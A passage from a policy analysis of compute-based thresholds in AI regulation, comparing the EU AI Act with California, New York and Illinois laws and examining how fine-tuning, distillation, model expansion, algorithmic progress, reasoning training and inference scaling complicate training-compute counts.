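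Pistillo's argument has two weaknesses. First, it relies heavily on a recital, which can help interpret an article but cannot override it. Pistillo applies this rule himself when he rejects a broad reading of another recital on research. Second, a company whose employees all use the model in California may not be putting it into service "in the Union". Pistillo suggests that the Act could still apply if employees in Europe used the model's output, but he regards the whole question of internal deployment as open.

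If the opposing reading prevails, a company could train an internal model far above 10^25 FLOP without notifying the Commission. A model that it later releases might go uncounted for only months. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. A model that is never released could stay out of the European count permanently.

The American state laws avoid this dispute because they define a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started training, a frontier model. In California, large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. The state keeps these summaries confidential, so they add to what it knows but don't improve the public count.

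### Models already on the market

Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This transition period covers Llama 3.1 405B, although its training compute was well above the threshold. Mondaq reports that the Digital Omnibus did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

The transition mainly delays duties and the information that comes with them, but it may also cover some newer versions of older models. Arnold & Porter explain that the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run and including all later development. A provider might therefore argue that a version released in 2026 is still the older model if it came from the same pre-training run. If the Commission accepted this, some recent capabilities would also fall under the 2027 deadline.

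Illinois delays some duties instead of exempting older models. The framework and audit duties start a year after the disclosure duty, so during 2027 the state will know who the large developers are before it can see any audit of their safety practices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law's whistleblower rules also apply from January 2027.

### One developer under four laws

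Suppose a company with $300 million in annual revenue trains a general-purpose model using 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is twice the American threshold and 20 times the European one. The company releases the model in all four jurisdictions in February 2027.

| Law | Main duties after release | Duties avoided because of revenue | If the company keeps the model in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 15 days | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments, including those on internal use | Incident reports |
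| New York RAISE Act | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | Incident reports if the company develops or operates the model in New York |
| Illinois SB 315 | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours | As in California, plus a disclosure statement, a fee and a yearly audit | Incident reports |
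| EU AI Act | Notification; evaluation and attack-testing; incident reports; cybersecurity; technical documentation; information for downstream companies; copyright policy; training summary | None | Disputed |

The three states also prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Because the model is far above the threshold, an open-source licence would not reduce the company's European duties unless the company persuaded the Commission that the model posed no systemic risk.

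New York's Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so a company doing all its work in Texas would be outside it. This matters most for models kept in-house, because a company that offers its model to the public would have to give up customers in New York to avoid the Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* suggests that the geographic limit could help the law survive a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts state interference with interstate trade.

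### The case for exemptions

Some compliance costs are about the same for small and large companies. If a framework and an audit cost $2 million a year, they would take 4% of revenue at a company earning $50 million, but only 0.04% at one earning $5 billion. SB 53's findings say the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The revenue floor goes further because it also relieves small companies at the frontier. In another finding, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

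There was also a political reason to keep the law narrow. California's governor had vetoed an earlier, broader bill. In its analysis of the replacement, SB 53, the California State Assembly called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and emphasised that it targeted developers with very high compute and more than $500 million in revenue. A bill without the revenue floor would have covered more developers, but it might not have become law.

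Research exemptions protect work that may improve safety, such as experiments on deliberately flawed models. Outside researchers can inspect and test the published weights of open models, which makes up for some of the missing paperwork, but they cannot recover the full training history from the weights.

Most of these arguments justify lighter duties, but they are weaker reasons for not collecting a short notice with the developer's name and the estimated training compute. A company that can afford a run of 10^26 FLOP can also afford to file that notice, although secrecy remains a real objection for defence work.

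### Have developers changed their behaviour?

There appears to be no public evidence that a developer has kept a model just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP to avoid a law. There is also no documented case of a company limiting its revenue, splitting itself up, choosing an open licence or leaving a market because of one of these exemptions. However, the rules are recent, and two of the three state laws have not yet taken effect.

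Economists look for this kind of avoidance by checking for bunching, an unusual number of cases just below a threshold. Suppose 40 models had training compute between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and that without a law about half would fall on each side of the EU threshold. If five developers shortened their runs to stay below it, there would be 25 models below and 15 above. But chance alone would put at least 25 models below the threshold about 8% of the time.

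Errors in the compute estimates would make the pattern even harder to see. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP might be estimated at anywhere from 6.4 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Some of the shortened runs would then seem to be above the threshold.

A small company that crosses 10^26 FLOP gains only light duties under the American laws, so it has little reason to stop short. An open-source provider that crosses 10^25 FLOP in Europe loses its documentation relief and takes on the systemic-risk duties at the same time. These incentives suggest that bunching just below a threshold is most likely among open models in Europe, where the law also requires the least documentation from developers below the threshold.

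## Fine-tuning, distillation and other reuse of existing models

A developer who builds on an existing model starts with capabilities that earlier computation produced. If the developer reports only the compute used in its own training run, the figure can leave out most of the compute behind the new model's capabilities. The technique determines how much is left out and whether anyone can add it back.

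Fine-tuning and model expansion both start from an existing model's weights, but expansion adds untrained parameters and trains the enlarged model. In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of an older one (the teacher) without reusing the teacher's weights.

| Technique | What the new model inherits | New computation | Who can work out the total | Who reports it under the EU AI Act |
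|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | All the original weights | Training on additional data | The company that fine-tunes, if it knows the original compute | The original provider for its own later training; another company only if its modification is large enough |
| Distillation | Behaviour learned from the teacher's outputs | Running the teacher and training the student | A company that owns both models; otherwise probably nobody | The student's provider, without the teacher's training |
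| Model expansion | The smaller model's weights | Training the enlarged model | The company that expands the model, if it knows the original compute | As for fine-tuning |

### The Commission's one-third test

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that modifies someone else's model (a "downstream modifier") as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

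The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed limit because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP for a model with 7 billion parameters and ten times as much for one with 70 billion. Someone modifying the larger model would therefore reach a fixed limit with less data.

However, the one-third criterion allows very large amounts of compute to be added to the largest models. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of which is about 1.27 × 10^25. A company could add 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to that model without meeting the criterion, even though a new model trained with the same amount would be presumed to pose systemic risk.

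A modifier that becomes the provider of a general-purpose model without systemic risk must document only its changes and new training data. Its copyright policy and public training summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the other systemic-risk duties. The Commission's reason is that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

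The guidelines also set fallback limits for a modifier that does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it. If the original model has systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, the limit is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the 10^23 FLOP above which the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose.

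The European Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Its guidelines call the criterion "primarily forward-looking", because few modifications were large enough to meet it in 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

### The same addition under different rules

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and later training adds 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP. The addition is 25% of the original, less than a third, but it brings the total to 1.125 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold.

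If the original developer also does the later training, the European Commission treats that training as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. The developer must track the model's cumulative training compute and notify the Commission when it expects the total to cross 10^25 FLOP.

If an independent company makes the addition, the one-third test applies instead. The company does not become a provider, so it does not have to notify the Commission. The original developer's total remains 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the finished model took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, but neither company has to report that sum. If the Commission learned about the model, it could still designate it on other evidence.

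This gap exists only for base models trained with more than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP but less than the 10^25 threshold. A modifier who stays within the one-third limit can raise the total to at most four thirds of the original compute, which would not take a smaller base model past the threshold. With one modifier, the unreported total cannot exceed about 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP.

The outcome changes if the company cannot find out or estimate the base model's compute. Because the base model is below 10^25, the fallback limit of 3.3 × 10^22 applies, and the addition is almost 70 times that limit. The company therefore becomes a provider, although it would have stayed outside the rules if it had known the base model's compute. It must document its modification, but it still cannot calculate whether the total crossed 10^25.

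Even an honest estimate can determine whether a modifier counts as a provider, because the guidelines allow compute estimates an error of up to 30%. If the developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP for the base model but the true figure is 6.3 × 10^24, the modifier's added compute is about 36% of the original and the modifier should have become a provider.

The two parts of the calculation may also use different definitions of compute. For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines define training compute as the operations that directly contribute to parameter updates. To assess whether a model has crossed 10^25 FLOP, providers use the broader cumulative total, which includes compute used to generate private synthetic data. Suppose the modifier used another 10^24 FLOP to generate private training data. Its total would be 3.25 × 10^24 FLOP, or 36% of the original model's training compute, but on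 this wording only the 25% used for direct training would appear to count towards the one-third test.

California's SB 53 adds the compute for the original training run to the compute for the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, with no one-third test. The model in this example is far below California's threshold. If both amounts were ten times larger, the base would have used 9 × 10^25 operations and the addition 2.25 × 10^25. The total of 1.125 × 10^26 would make the result a frontier model if one developer did all the work.

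The position is less clear when a second company does the additional training. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the person has used or intends to use, so the second company could argue that its own 2.25 × 10^25 operations do not make it a frontier developer, even if the model meets the definition of a frontier model.

If three independent companies each make a third of the addition, one after another, each adds 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP in the European example, about 8% of the original training compute. The total rises to 9.75 × 10^24, then 1.05 × 10^25, then 1.125 × 10^25. The second company's work takes the total across the threshold, but none of the three becomes a provider. The last company may not know that the version it downloaded had already been modified from the base model.

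| Who makes the addition | EU, under the Commission's guidelines | California, with both amounts ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer | The total crosses 10^25; the developer must notify | The total crosses 10^26; the model is a frontier model |
| One other company that knows the original compute | 25% of the original; the company does not become a provider | The total crosses 10^26, but the company's status is uncertain |
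| One other company that cannot learn or estimate the original compute | Above the fallback limit; the company becomes a provider | No fallback limit; its status is uncertain |
| Three other companies in succession | About 8% each; none becomes a provider | Each company's status is uncertain |

In California, it is also unclear whose modifications the third company in the chain should add. If it counts only the original run and its own work, the total is 9.75 × 10^25. If it also counts the previous two modifications, the total is 1.125 × 10^26. A rule that required the full sum would work only if each company passed its compute figure to the next.

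In 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, reportedly built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Whether the Commission's criterion makes Cursor a provider depends on the ratio between Cursor's training compute and Moonshot's. Cursor knows its own compute but has to obtain or estimate Moonshot's. A regulator would need both numbers, but it wouldn't know to ask for them from a product name that doesn't mention the base model.

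### A 15% line for fine-tuning

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose counting fine-tuning towards the threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one step or several. They wrote mainly about Executive Order 14110, which left unclear whether fine-tuning counted.

They derive the figure from a scaling law. In the experiments behind that law, loss varied by about 1% by chance, so they look for an improvement of 2% before concluding that a model has really become better. If loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.15, the necessary increase in compute is:

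0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A developer therefore needs about 14.4% more compute, which the paper rounds up to 15%. In the example above, the single addition of 25% would count. The three smaller additions would also count if the regulator combined them, although the paper does not explain how the last company would learn how much compute the others had used.

The proposal would not affect most fine-tuning, which usually takes far less than 15% of the original model's training compute. By the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. For a model that cost $100 million to train, reaching the 15% threshold would take about $15 million of fine-tuning, which few small organisations could afford.

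But the derivation uses loss during general training, while companies often fine-tune a model to improve a particular skill. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves show test scores for three families of models, Bloomz, Flan and Minerva, before and after fine-tuning, and say the effect on narrow tasks can be significant. In every case the fine-tuning used less than 10% of the original compute, so the 15% rule would not have counted it. They also cite a technique that can greatly improve performance with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

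One of the paper's illustrations does not follow from its rule. The paper states that models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 operations would fall within the American threshold of 10^26, but adding 15% more operations brings the total to only about 1.7 × 10^25. An addition just above 15% brings the total to 10^26 only if the original model used at least 8.7 × 10^25.

California's vetoed SB 1047, a forerunner of SB 53, used a fixed amount of compute instead of a percentage. It would have covered a model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, but only if the original model was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

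### The distillation loophole

Distillation makes the accounting harder because the student model may contain none of the teacher's weights, and its files may not show that a teacher existed. The distillation loophole arises when a developer reports the student's training but omits the compute-intensive teacher that helped produce it.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) discusses the case of DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. That figure did not include the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model that served as V3's teacher and gave it part of its ability.

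The example also shows how a correction can overcount. DeepSeek built R1 on the base version of V3, so the two models share their largest training run. V3 used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the simple formula. If 20% of R1's training compute came after pre-training, as the JRC study estimates, R1's total was about 4.1 × 10^24. Adding the two totals gives 7.4 × 10^24 but counts the shared base twice. Counting it once gives about 4.1 × 10^24, plus smaller amounts for V3's own post-training and for running R1. All these totals are below the EU threshold.

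Casper and colleagues propose that developers count all the computation used in a project, including computation used to train a teacher model, to build discarded versions of the model and to produce outputs bought from other companies. Developers could exclude work that only reduces risks to society, but would have to justify each exclusion in an itemised report that an auditor could check. They would add a cost threshold as a second trigger, because a company may know what it paid for a teacher's outputs but not how much computation produced them.

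They would also exempt models and datasets that a developer gets free from others. Open models often come without reliable compute figures, and anyone else can build on them. The exemption would not cover models or datasets that the same developer released shortly before starting the new model, for example within six months. Otherwise, a developer could publish a half-finished model, continue training it and count only the compute used after publication. Their definition of a developer includes companies that formally work together.

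The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include large AI developers, takes a narrower approach. As Casper and colleagues describe its 2024 guidance, developers would count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches and repeated calculations. Casper and colleagues argue that this lets developers omit substantial parts of their work. Both sides have an interest in the rules, since the Forum represents companies that would be bound by them, while one of the paper's three authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, and the other two held fellowships from it.

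The European Commission also excludes calculations repeated to save memory and the training of a teacher model, even one the provider owns. But its rule on private synthetic data does cover the operations used to run the teacher.

Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 400 billion active parameters, using 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It then trains a student model with 40 billion active parameters, using 3 × 10^24 FLOP for ordinary text, plus additional compute for a further trillion tokens that the teacher generates. Generating those tokens takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the student on them takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

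| What the company counts | Student's total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student's own training | 3.2 × 10^24 | No |
| The student's training and the generation of private data, as under the Commission's guidelines | 4.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Those amounts and the teacher's training, as Casper and colleagues propose | 4.4 × 10^25 | Yes |

The student's total also depends heavily on who owns the teacher. If the company had downloaded the same teacher for free, Casper and colleagues would exempt the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train it. The student's total would fall to about 4 × 10^24, although its weights could be identical. Their rule measures what a developer spends on a project, which helps identify well-resourced companies, but it can give two equally capable students totals that differ by a factor of ten.

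Under their exemption, a company in the earlier fine-tuning example that downloads the 9 × 10^24 FLOP base model for free would count only the 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP it adds. Their rule is more lenient here than a cumulative count. They leave open how regulators should treat further work on an open model that has already crossed a threshold, but note that a second, lower threshold for such work may be appealing.

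### Should a student carry its teacher's full compute?

Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward each student takes no account of how much the student learned from the teacher. A student trained on ten million tokens from the teacher would have the same 4 × 10^25 FLOP added to its total as one trained on a trillion. If ten companies each trained a student from the same teacher, their declarations would together include 4 × 10^26 FLOP of teacher training, ten times the actual amount. Dividing the teacher's compute among the students would avoid the repeated counting, but when the first company files its report, nobody knows how many students there will be.

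Erben and colleagues know of no reliable way to convert an improvement in the student model into a share of the teacher's compute, even if every company disclosed its training methods. They would count the compute used to run a teacher when its outputs depend on the student's current state, but not the compute used to train a teacher that stays unchanged. They would also count the compute of both models when the two improve each other during training.

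They also warn that accounting rules can discourage useful techniques such as distillation. A small student model costs less to run and uses less energy than its teacher. If the rules always counted the teacher's training compute toward the student's total, the student's developer might face duties meant for the most advanced models, even when the student could do only a few simple tasks.

These objections matter less when the total is used as a first screen than when it is used to measure the student's capability. A company that owns a teacher above the threshold knows the relevant figure, and a regulator could ask it to declare the connection between the two models before deciding whether the student needs testing. This would also help with teachers that the company keeps internal.

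Pistillo and Villalobos propose something similar. One option is to apply the rules to every student model whose teacher was above the threshold, regardless of the student's own compute. The other is to lower the threshold tenfold for models that learned from other models, to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. DeepSeek-V3, whose own compute is only a third of the ordinary EU threshold, would be well above the lower one.

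The factor of ten also covers two related techniques from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a trained program helps a new one learn the same task, and the new one may eventually surpass it. In one experiment, this reduced the number of training steps by a factor of 9.58. Reincarnation reuses a trained program to train another faster. It reduced compute 10- to 15-fold when the aim was to match the earlier program, but only 2- to 5-fold when the aim was to surpass it.

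The evidence for language models is less uniform. In one distillation experiment the paper cites, student models matched the performance of ordinary models with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. Another developer distilled a small model from Llama 2 with 50 times less compute. Several of the paper's other examples compare model sizes, and a student ten times smaller than its teacher is not necessarily as capable. A tenfold adjustment would therefore be too strict for some students and too lenient for others.

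Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has publicly claimed that others carried out large-scale distillation through its API. It has an interest in presenting such use as a threat. As the owner of the alleged teacher model, it can count the requests and the computation it used to answer them, but it cannot see which answers another company kept for training or how much the resulting model improved.

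The computation in such a case could be tiny compared with the threshold. If a teacher with 100 billion active parameters wrote 10 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, generating them would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.02% of the EU threshold of 10^25. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data appears to require counting this computation, but doing so would rarely affect whether the student crossed the threshold. The student's developer would also have to estimate the amount, because the teacher ran on another company's servers.

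### Expanded and combined models

Model expansion can save computation because part of the larger model is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collect estimates that it saves 20 to 76% of the computation needed to train a model of the same size from scratch. A developer may count only the later training and omit the smaller model's. Even if the developer counts both stages correctly, the total may understate the larger model's capabilities.

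When one developer does all the work, the AI Act's cumulative count should include the compute used to train the initial small model, but it does not correct for the compute saved by expanding that model instead of training a larger one from scratch. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 10^24 FLOP, expands it and trains it further with another 4 × 10^24, for a cumulative total of 5 × 10^24. If expansion saved 20%, a comparable model trained from scratch would have needed 6.25 × 10^24 FLOP. With a saving of 50%, it would have needed 10^25, and with 76%, about 2.1 × 10^25.

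Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the European threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or to 2 × 10^24 on a more cautious assumption. The American figures would be ten times higher. The more cautious figures rely on the 76% saving, which came from an image model. Two language models in the same experiment had savings of 39% and 60%. All three models were small by current standards, so the savings could be different for a model near the threshold.

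Developers can also combine several trained models into one mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the compute of the largest component instead of the sum, because combining models does not necessarily create new abilities. A model made from ten components of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would then stay below the EU threshold, although training the components took 9 × 10^25 FLOP in total. They acknowledge that developers could exploit this rule and suggest reconsidering it if that happens.

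### Testing whether the model has changed

A regulator could instead compare what a model does before and after it is modified. The JRC's *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models*, a companion to the study by Erben and colleagues, covers this approach. It does not set Commission policy either, but the approach fits the Commission's underlying criterion, a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third test only indicates that such a change is likely.

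A behavioural test could identify changes that need little computation. In the JRC study's example, fine-tuning made a small model much better at mathematical word problems but used far too little computation to meet the one-third test. Comparing the model's scores before and after would reveal the change. A comparison could also show that a model had stopped refusing dangerous requests, even if its general ability was the same. The number of companies that had made the changes would not matter, as long as the regulator compared the final model with the original base.

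The regulator would still have to decide which tests to use and how large a difference in scores makes a model new. Small differences can be due to chance. If a model answers 60% of 500 questions correctly, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such independent scores is about 3.1 points, so a gain of 3 points would be weak evidence of a real change. A larger test would reduce this uncertainty but would still miss an important new skill that its questions didn't cover.

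A developer that modifies a model can estimate the training compute before it starts, but it cannot test the new model's behaviour until it has at least a partly trained version. Requiring every company that fine-tunes a model to run a full set of tests would also be expensive. Regulators could use a compute threshold to select the larger modifications for testing, and add separate triggers for changes to sensitive capabilities or safeguards.

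### Fine-tuned models in usage records

Fine-tuning also affects who can report on a model's use. If a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the base provider usually keeps the weights on its servers, so it can count the training operations and every later request. The customer knows more about who uses the product and what they want from it.

Suppose a legal software company fine-tunes a model in this way and offers it to 50,000 lawyers, who make two million requests a month. The base provider may record two million requests from one business account, while the software company records the same requests from 50,000 users. Adding the two companies' request totals would count each request twice, and counting only the base provider's accounts would miss nearly all the users.

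The European Commission says in a footnote that control of the weights may also be an important factor in deciding whether the provider or the customer modified a model through an API. If the Commission decides that the provider did, the compute from the new training counts toward the provider's cumulative total. In the earlier example, the provider would then have to notify the Commission that the model had crossed 10^25 FLOP, even though the customer chose the data and paid for the training.

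If the legal software company instead runs a modified open-weight model on its own computers, the original developer's count misses both the fine-tuning and the two million requests, and only the software company could report them.

Distillation through an API can inflate a provider's usage count. If 5 million of its 100 million monthly requests only generate training data for another company, counting them all as ordinary use overstates it by about 5%. Once the other company releases the model trained on this data, people who switch to it no longer appear in the original provider's count.

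## Capability gained without more training compute

A developer can count every operation in a training run correctly and still report a total that understates the model's capability, because the relationship between training compute and capability changes over time. The same 10^25 operations produce a more capable model each year as algorithms and training data improve. Some newer kinds of training also add far more capability per operation than older ones, and a finished model can solve harder problems if it computes for longer before answering.

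### Better algorithms and data

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year. After t years, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP needs only:

10^25 ÷ g^t

After two years, the same capability would take about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train at g = 3 and about 2.8 × 10^23 at g = 6. To keep covering it, a legislature would have to divide its threshold by 9 in the first case and by 36 in the second.

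The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts g between 2 and 6, based on a 2024 study. Researchers who examined newer models in late 2025 mostly found higher values.

A single test is a poor basis for such estimates because new models soon answer nearly every question correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. It gives each model a capability score and each test a difficulty score, and a model earns about half the marks on a test when the two scores are equal. Epoch AI publishes and regularly updates a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

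They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F in this way:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. Meta's Llama models provided an estimate of k, because Meta had trained several sizes with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. If b rises by that much, ln F can fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, without any loss of capability. The annual factor is therefore:

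g = e^1.77 ≈ 5.9

This result depends heavily on k, which comes from three Llama families with four models each. The Llama 2 family alone gives a g of about 4, and the Llama 3.1 family gives about 20. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference, and their full range for g is 1 to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures something closer to what a regulator needs. It estimates how quickly later developers reduced the compute needed to match an existing capability. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median line gives a g of 16. A weighted average gives 60, but the author chose the weights subjectively.

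Anson Ho, who led the Rosetta Stone study, reviewed the field in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Published estimates ranged from 1.1 to 300. His best guess was 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 50.

| Source | Annual factor g | Compute needed after two years for a 10^25 capability |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 | 2.5 × 10^24 to 2.8 × 10^23 |
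| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 10^23 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 2.8 × 10^21 |

Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, so a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP would take 10^23 two years later. The European Commission generally starts to treat a language model as general-purpose at 10^23 FLOP. Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay from February 2026, cites a guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a study of open models that found about threefold.

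The estimates differ so much partly because companies rarely disclose their training compute. Many methods also assume that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Ho acknowledges that this assumption may have made one of his earlier estimates up to nine times too fast. Developers may also tune models to do well on tests, which would exaggerate their progress in practical work.

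Researchers also disagree about where the gains come from. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so if efficiency grows tenfold a year (g = 10), the later model should be about a million times as efficient. Their designs do not seem different enough to account for that. Ho thinks better data explains much of the gap, since developers now filter their training text carefully and write or generate material to teach the skills they want.

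*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers another explanation, which is that some improvements help more at larger scales. In its experiments, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending these trends to 10^23 FLOP gives a more than 20,000-fold gain, but most of that figure is extrapolation because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP.

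If this explanation is right, part of the measured progress came from developers building ever larger models, and progress would slow if they stopped. A threshold that the law automatically divided by 6 every year might then fall much too fast. Barnett points out that if progress continues regardless, a threshold has to keep falling until monitoring becomes impractical, for example because one consumer graphics chip is enough to train a dangerous model.

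### Reasoning training

Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem in intermediate steps, mainly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and 95% on the hardest problems in the mathematics test MATH, compared with 48% and 50% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI, in an article written with Google DeepMind's AI policy newsletter, estimates that the extra training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o.

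The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 is imperfect because OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o. o1 also uses more compute for each answer, so the extra training may not account for all of the improvement. The DeepSeek case is better documented. The score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

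These results support the first of Epoch AI's three objections to current compute thresholds, that a simple total weights every operation equally. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates very roughly that reasoning training lets a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 9 × 10^23 for reasoning training. The total is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold, but the model may perform like one that took 9 × 10^25 to pre-train.

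Earlier generations of GPT each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. Competitors were pressing OpenAI to release a better model, and it had neither the time nor the data to apply new techniques at GPT-4.5's scale. It seems to have applied them to a smaller model instead, GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks.

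The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more computation overall. The Commission's count excludes exploratory experiments, so a declared total would have shown the smaller final run but not the growth in research computing.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has also risen faster since reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, after which the score grew almost twice as fast as before. The timing suggests that reasoning models contributed, but developers changed many other things in the same period.

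Reasoning training may cause a large but one-time shift for compute thresholds. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for this training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. If it starts at 10% of pre-training compute, one tenfold increase makes the two equal, and further growth would then raise the reported total as well. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The gain per operation may also shrink. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that xAI used roughly 10^26 FLOP on post-training for Grok 4, which does not seem to have improved its performance much.

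Epoch AI's second objection concerns computation outside pre-training and post-training, such as distillation, synthetic data generation, and the use of reward models, which are separate models that score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as the model's pre-training. The EU total includes private synthetic data, but Executive Order 14110 did not count any synthetic data. Epoch AI adds that legislators could update the threshold periodically if only pre-training algorithms were improving. However, the mix of methods is also changing, and a single new number cannot correct for that when nobody has measured each method's effect well.

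### More computation for each answer

A model can also use more inference compute, either by writing out a longer chain of reasoning or by producing many answers and selecting one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls these sequential and parallel scaling. In experiments, each tenfold increase in inference compute often adds about the same number of percentage points to accuracy.

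The Go program AlphaGo Zero played much better when it searched ahead before choosing moves, with no additional training compute. Without search, its trained network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Search raised the same network's rating to 5,185, far above any human player.

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, distinguishes between using this extra computation during deployment and using it during training. A threshold is harder to apply to deployment, because the law classifies a model before anyone knows how much computation it will use to answer users' questions.

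An earlier version of his paper, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, includes a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need about 27 times its usual inference compute to perform like one trained with 10^25 FLOP. With 10,000 times the usual amount, it would perform like a model trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. The factor of 0.7 is uncertain. In the research he relies on, a tenfold increase in inference compute had the same effect as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training compute. At the low end of that range, the 10,000-fold increase in his example would only make the model perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

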